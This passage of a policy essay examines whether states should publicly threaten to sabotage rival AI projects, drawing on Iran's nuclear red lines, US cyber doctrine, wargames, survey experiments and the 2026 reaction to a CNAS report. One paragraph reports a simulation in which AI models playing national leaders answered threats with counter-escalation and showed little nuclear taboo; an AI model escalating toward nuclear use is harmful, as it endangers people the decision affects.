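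In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, held up a cartoon bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it with a marker. He said Iran must not finish medium enrichment. Analysts took this to mean that Iran must not accumulate roughly 240 to 250 kg of uranium gas enriched to nearly 20%, enough for one bomb after further enrichment. President Obama's line was much looser. He declined to name a quantity and said only that the United States would prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

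Iran appeared to notice Netanyahu's limit. By November 2013 it had produced about 410 kg of the 20% gas, far more than the limit, but it had converted much of this into an oxide for reactor fuel and kept only about 196 kg as gas. International inspectors measured the stockpile and reported it every few months, so everyone could see how close Iran was to the limit.

Iran's response to Netanyahu's red line is probably the best evidence that a precise public line can restrain a technology programme. It is not conclusive, because Iran also wanted reactor fuel, economic sanctions were hurting it, and the more conciliatory Hassan Rouhani won its presidential election in June 2013. That November, Iran agreed to dilute or convert the rest of its uranium gas enriched to 20%. But it had kept installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, which shortened the time it would need to make bomb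 fuel without adding to the quantity Netanyahu had singled out. Better algorithms could undermine a limit on computing power in the same way, by making AI systems more capable without using more of it.

A broader agreement in 2015 capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. In April 2021 an explosion, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz. Within days Iran was enriching to 60% for the first time. Sabotage can evidently speed up a rival's program, which the early rungs of the AI ladder are meant to slow.

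By the autumn of 2022 Iran had enough 60% uranium for a bomb if enriched further, which passed the limit Netanyahu had drawn. Israel did not openly attack the enrichment plants until June 2025, when the stockpile had reached about 441 kg, enough for ten bombs at the inspectors' benchmark of 42 kg each. By then Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences. That opportunity probably explains the timing of the attack better than Netanyahu's red line does.

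The United States joined the war by bombing three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving notice, and President Trump publicly thanked it for the warning. A ceasefire followed within hours. The AI ladder is meant to make it possible for governments to recognise a limited response as limited, and these two governments did so through private messages during a war.

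The restraint ended on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American and Israeli officials gave several reasons for the war, including Iran's missiles and its violent suppression of protests, so the war was not simply about enforcing a nuclear red line. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that talks had stalled by early December despite a memorandum signed in June, and that the two sides were still exchanging strikes.

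The attacks badly damaged Iran's nuclear sites, but it is unclear how much of the programme survives. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported experts' warnings that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60% for up to ten bombs. In October, Iran was refusing inspectors access to the damaged sites, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council* (2026). In November, the inspectors could not verify an underground plant and the 441 kg stockpile was in question, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026). By then Netanyahu was claiming that Iran was reviving its programme, and he was calling for an end to the threat, according to CBS News' *Netanyahu says it's time to remove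 Iran threat "once and for all"*.

In 2013 inspectors could report Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium to the kilogram, but after the attacks outsiders had to guess its size. A state that attacked a rival's AI project might similarly lose track of the project's progress, and would then have worse information when deciding whether to attack again. An AI project would also be harder to set back than an enrichment program if the developer had copied its models to other sites.

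Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, so the strikes on Iran are weak evidence of whether either would dare to bomb the other's datacenters. Leaders sometimes hold back even against much weaker states. In August 2012 Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people there a year later, he accepted a Russian-brokered deal to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons instead of striking.

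### The undefined line on cyberattack

The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of American nuclear policy, said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". These could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilian infrastructure or on the systems that control nuclear weapons. The passage does not mention cyberattacks, but Wildeford and Delaney, like many other readers, take it to cover them. The 2022 review kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" and rejected a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, partly because rivals were developing non-nuclear means of doing strategic damage. Neither review specified how much damage would lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons.

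Hendrycks and Khoja think this vagueness has worked. They write that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid and that no rival seems interested in finding out exactly where the line is. A 2015 attack on Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons, gives this some support. Russian hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers there. But Russia was also fighting in eastern Ukraine at the time, which may be enough to explain the attack.

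Russia and China may have refrained from causing a blackout because they feared a nuclear or conventional reply or economic damage to themselves, or because they saw nothing to gain in peacetime. Only their internal records could show which, and those are secret. Even proof that fear of retaliation deterred them would not show that ambiguity helped, since a precise red line might have worked just as well.

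Rivals have also done a good deal short of crossing the line. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently to prepare to disrupt them in a crisis. The United States did not treat these intrusions as grounds for war. The undefined line may have prevented a blackout, but it did not stop the preparations for one, and with automated AI research rivals worry most about the preparations.

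Unlike automated AI research, a nationwide blackout or an invasion of Taiwan would be obvious to everyone. The United States tries to deter such an invasion without saying whether it would fight. MIRI describes this policy as ambiguous but with an implicit red line at the start of a large-scale attack.

The American cyber policy is also a problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could risk a nuclear response. The ladder's third rung includes attacks on the power plants that supply datacenters, and some of those plants also supply homes and hospitals. Beijing might see such an attack as a limited warning about AI, while Washington saw it as a strategic attack on civilian infrastructure. To make the AI ladder clear, the United States would have to say whether its nuclear threat covers such attacks, and so give up some of the vagueness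 that Hendrycks and Khoja admire.

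## Would public threats provoke? Games, surveys and reactions so far

A rival that fully understands a threat may still respond by working faster, hiding its work or preparing to strike first. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit that does much of its work for the US government, expect this if states adopt MAIM. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Because neither side could tell when the other was close to a dangerous system, they expect each to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and they warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

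One of the three, Mazarr, developed the objection in 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither superpower being able to get away with striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The essay includes a summary written by ChatGPT, which Mazarr endorses, warning that threats encourage "secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability".

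These objections could both be right if a rival half-believes the threat, although a threat that nobody believes should not put anyone on a hair trigger. If Beijing thought a threat had a one-in-five chance of being genuine, China might not stop a project but might move it underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the RAND researchers mistake self-defence for aggression. In their view, the coercive act is the bid for total dominance, and a threat to sabotage it only preserves a balance of power. They agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could start a war, but say these dangers come with any race to superintelligence. They expect that, without agreed rules, states will attack each other's projects anyway, and with less warning.

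RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives this reply some support. It models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, although both would grow faster if neither did. Mutual sabotage results even without any "wonder weapons" in the model. Adding possible preemptive strikes makes the race less stable, which is Mazarr's point. Results like these depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses, and nobody knows the real ones.

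Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the race creates the danger, announcing a threat could add to that danger. A government can prepare to sabotage a foreign project without saying so. A public ladder is therefore justified only if the benefit of fewer misunderstandings outweighs any fear and anger the announcement causes.

### A promise not to attack

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite declaration, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would make this promise official doctrine. The United States would also gather close intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and above all build resilience, meaning datacenters and a wider society that could survive an attack or an AI-related disaster. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to settle the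 matter, but thinks the promises would be a basis for further agreements.

Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also relies on resilience. It calls for the United States to toughen its AI industry and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. This would make temporarily falling behind less frightening, which would leave both sides with less reason to attack. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it.

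Mazarr's no-attack pledge depends on superintelligence arriving through many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one country control over the other. Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change this. Fully automated AI research might be one. A government that believed its rival was about to become unbeatable would have a strong reason to break the pledge, and the rival would know this when the pledge was made. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but American planners have never been willing to rely on that promise.

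### A threat in return

A state facing a public ladder could also answer with its own. Wildeford and Delaney describe, without quite endorsing, a strategy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardens those projects, and makes their progress difficult for an enemy to judge. They call the strategy risky, but say it keeps a decisive American victory possible and isn't obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed red lines.

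They also see a political reason why Washington might choose it. If China threatened American datacenters and the president then negotiated a slowdown, opponents could call even a good deal giving in to blackmail. A more public threat would make that accusation easier.

| Policy | What it tells the rival | What the state does with its own AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | "We may sabotage a bid for dominance." | Leaves them visible and open to sabotage |
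| No-attack pledge | "We will not attack your AI progress." | Disperses, conceals and hardens them |
| Counter-threat | "If you attack ours, we will retaliate massively." | Conceals and hardens them |

The pledge and the counter-threat are very different messages, but they require much the same construction. A Chinese analyst could not tell from satellite photographs of a new underground datacenter in Nevada whether Washington was making itself safe enough to keep a promise or preparing to race without interference. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr's plan would therefore need states to be quite open about their intentions to make up for the concealment, but the concealment would make their statements harder to believe.

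### Whether the threat is lawful

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that a threat is unlawful if the use of force it describes would be unlawful. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so a public threat to bomb a datacenter because it might produce a dominant system next year would probably break the Charter.

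Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and they expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger. Their claim is more a forecast about the law than a description of it. The legal status of the ladder's lower rungs is less clear. Governments disagree about how much damage makes a cyberattack a use of force. An attack that only corrupted a training run might not qualify, although it could still be unlawful interference in another country's affairs.

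The UN Charter bans threats of force whether or not they are public, but a published ladder would give the rival a document to cite at the Security Council. A threat to respond by "means of our own choosing" would be easier for a government's lawyers to defend than a threat of "a missile strike on the datacenter".

### What happens in games

Players in a game can face a threat that no government has yet made. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, an AI race game in which typically four teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies. Its developers found that government teams that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". They said this concern had been growing over time.

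The findings draw on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. They are useful, but they do not include a count of how often each kind of threat led to war. Fear of losing was enough to make some players attack, as Hendrycks and Khoja would predict. The games do not show whether a declared ladder would have stopped those players or made them attack sooner.

The facilitators also saw that disruptions to the supply of computer chips slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the game world less stable. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, reports something similar from AI tabletop exercises, where covert sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. If real sabotage worked this way, it could buy time for negotiations, which is one of the aims of MAIM's defenders. But each side would still face a rival that was advancing and now had a grievance.

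RAND's own series, the Day After AGI exercises, has a different purpose. Participants receive a scenario that is both an immediate crisis for the United States and a sign of where AI is heading, and a simulated national security adviser leads them through what it means and what to do (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025, *Infinite Potential*). This is a good way to find out what American officials would be unprepared for, but it shows little about whether Beijing would give in to a threat, because the players are working out Washington's response.

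AI systems have played such games too. In one 2026 simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models also showed little sign of the taboo that has kept human leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945, so their reactions to threats may not reliably predict human leaders' reactions either.

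A better test would give every group of players the same crisis but randomly vary whether the rival had published a ladder, issued a vague warning or said nothing. It would cost less than almost anything else governments do about AI. Players might still be bolder than leaders who could lose a real city, but comparing the groups would be informative.

### What happens in surveys

Survey researchers have run randomized experiments on threats, though not on threats about AI. In an experiment published in 2007, the political scientist Michael Tomz had American adults read about one country invading another. Some read that the president had stayed out from the start, and others that the president had promised to push back the invaders and then done nothing. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher in the second group, which is direct evidence that audience costs exist.

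Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that Americans penalized a president less for backing down if the president explained that new information had changed the decision. A president who had publicly threatened a Chinese AI project could easily cite new intelligence. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) found that some of the penalty in experiments like Tomz's comes from people who dislike the president for having threatened force at all, rather than for backing down.

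Tomz's respondents read about an explicit promise, so his result does not show how the public would react to a president who gave a vague warning and then ignored it. He also surveyed the public of the country making the threat, but whether a threat provokes depends more on the country receiving it.

Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston ran a survey experiment in China, published in the winter of 2017–18, about an imaginary crisis over islands that both China and Japan claim. Respondents were more willing to accept a Chinese retreat if the government justified it by China's peaceful character or by United Nations mediation than if it was giving in to American military threats. This is probably the most relevant survey result for threats over AI, and it supports Kurizaki's case for making them in private.

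Reactions also depend on the form of the attack. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage. If Chinese opinion is similar, threatening a cyber response might anger the public there less than threatening a missile strike. But a published ladder would include both, and newspapers would probably lead with the missile threat.

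### The reaction to Superpowers and AGI

Something like this happened in September 2026. On 27 August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report considers what the United States and China might do as artificial general intelligence (AGI) approaches. Its summary recommends that officials use a "scenario exercise" to rehearse when and how Washington might step in to keep China from reaching AGI. The summary also recommends diplomatic channels with China, and doesn't mention military strikes.

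Stokes discusses strikes in the body of the report. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes passages on sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes's view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French site Developpez.com, quotes Stokes describing strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that US agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

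Stokes's list of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures looks much like the MAIM ladder. But he was asking the government to study its options, while Hendrycks and his co-authors want it to tell its rival about them. The report also uses AGI as its trigger, which Hendrycks and Khoja reject as too vague.

Little of this appeared in the headlines. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, presented the report as a proposal for strikes. So did 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha whose headline calls the idea "utterly reckless". Guancha accused CNAS of using a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure. The word "reckless" came from an American critic, William Hartung of the Project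 on Government Oversight.

华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), published on a Chinese-language site in Canada, appears to be a fuller version of the same article. It acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but argues that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere. The Shanghai outlet 看看新闻全球眼 interviewed Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and its headline, *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), attributes the talk of attacking datacenters to American anxiety. The headline thus presented the threat to a Chinese audience as a sign of weakness, although threats are supposed to show resolve.

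This is thin evidence about how Beijing would react to a real ladder. Stokes cannot order an attack and would suffer no political damage if none took place, so Chinese officials had no threat to give in to or defy. The Chinese foreign ministry does not seem to have commented, and there is no sign that any Chinese laboratory changed its plans. The episode is better evidence of how the press would treat a public ladder. Journalists left out the conditions and the diplomacy, and kept the most violent option. An official ladder that began with espionage and put missile strikes near the end would probably get the same coverage, but Beijing would have to respond to it.

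### What the two governments have said

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have publicly threatened to attack the other's AI projects, or promised not to. Their public statements have mostly concerned talks. According to CNAS, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, notes that the two governments have announced the resumption of their official dialogue on AI. Before the presidents' planned meeting in Washington in September, Stokes said the best outcome would be for both sides to find the talks constructive.

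According to 华侨网, China's general position is that humans must keep control of military AI and that countries should not turn technology into a weapon. This would place Beijing publicly against an American escalation ladder, but it does not show what China would do if an American company were about to reach superintelligence.

Datacenters are already military targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, at the start of the war with the United States and Israel. Iranian state media said that Iran chose the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran was retaliating in a war, not trying to hold back AI research. Still, the strikes make it harder to dismiss the possibility of an attack on a datacenter,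 and they give governments wartime retaliation as another explanation to consider when one is hit.

Strategic ambiguity requires the rival to know that some threat exists, so the official silence does not quite qualify. Mazarr writes that Chinese experts, by most accounts, see the AI competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of sudden defeat. Stokes likewise finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. A public American threat might persuade Chinese leaders that they are in a race for dominance after all. A reader commenting on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* made a related complaint that the MAIM paper seemed intended to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

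Silence also has a drawback, because Chinese analysts with no official position to study may treat a report by a former White House official as a hint of what Washington is planning. American officials could correct that impression privately through the new AI channel. They could also use the channel to say which kinds of AI project worry them most, and wait for China's response before mentioning force.
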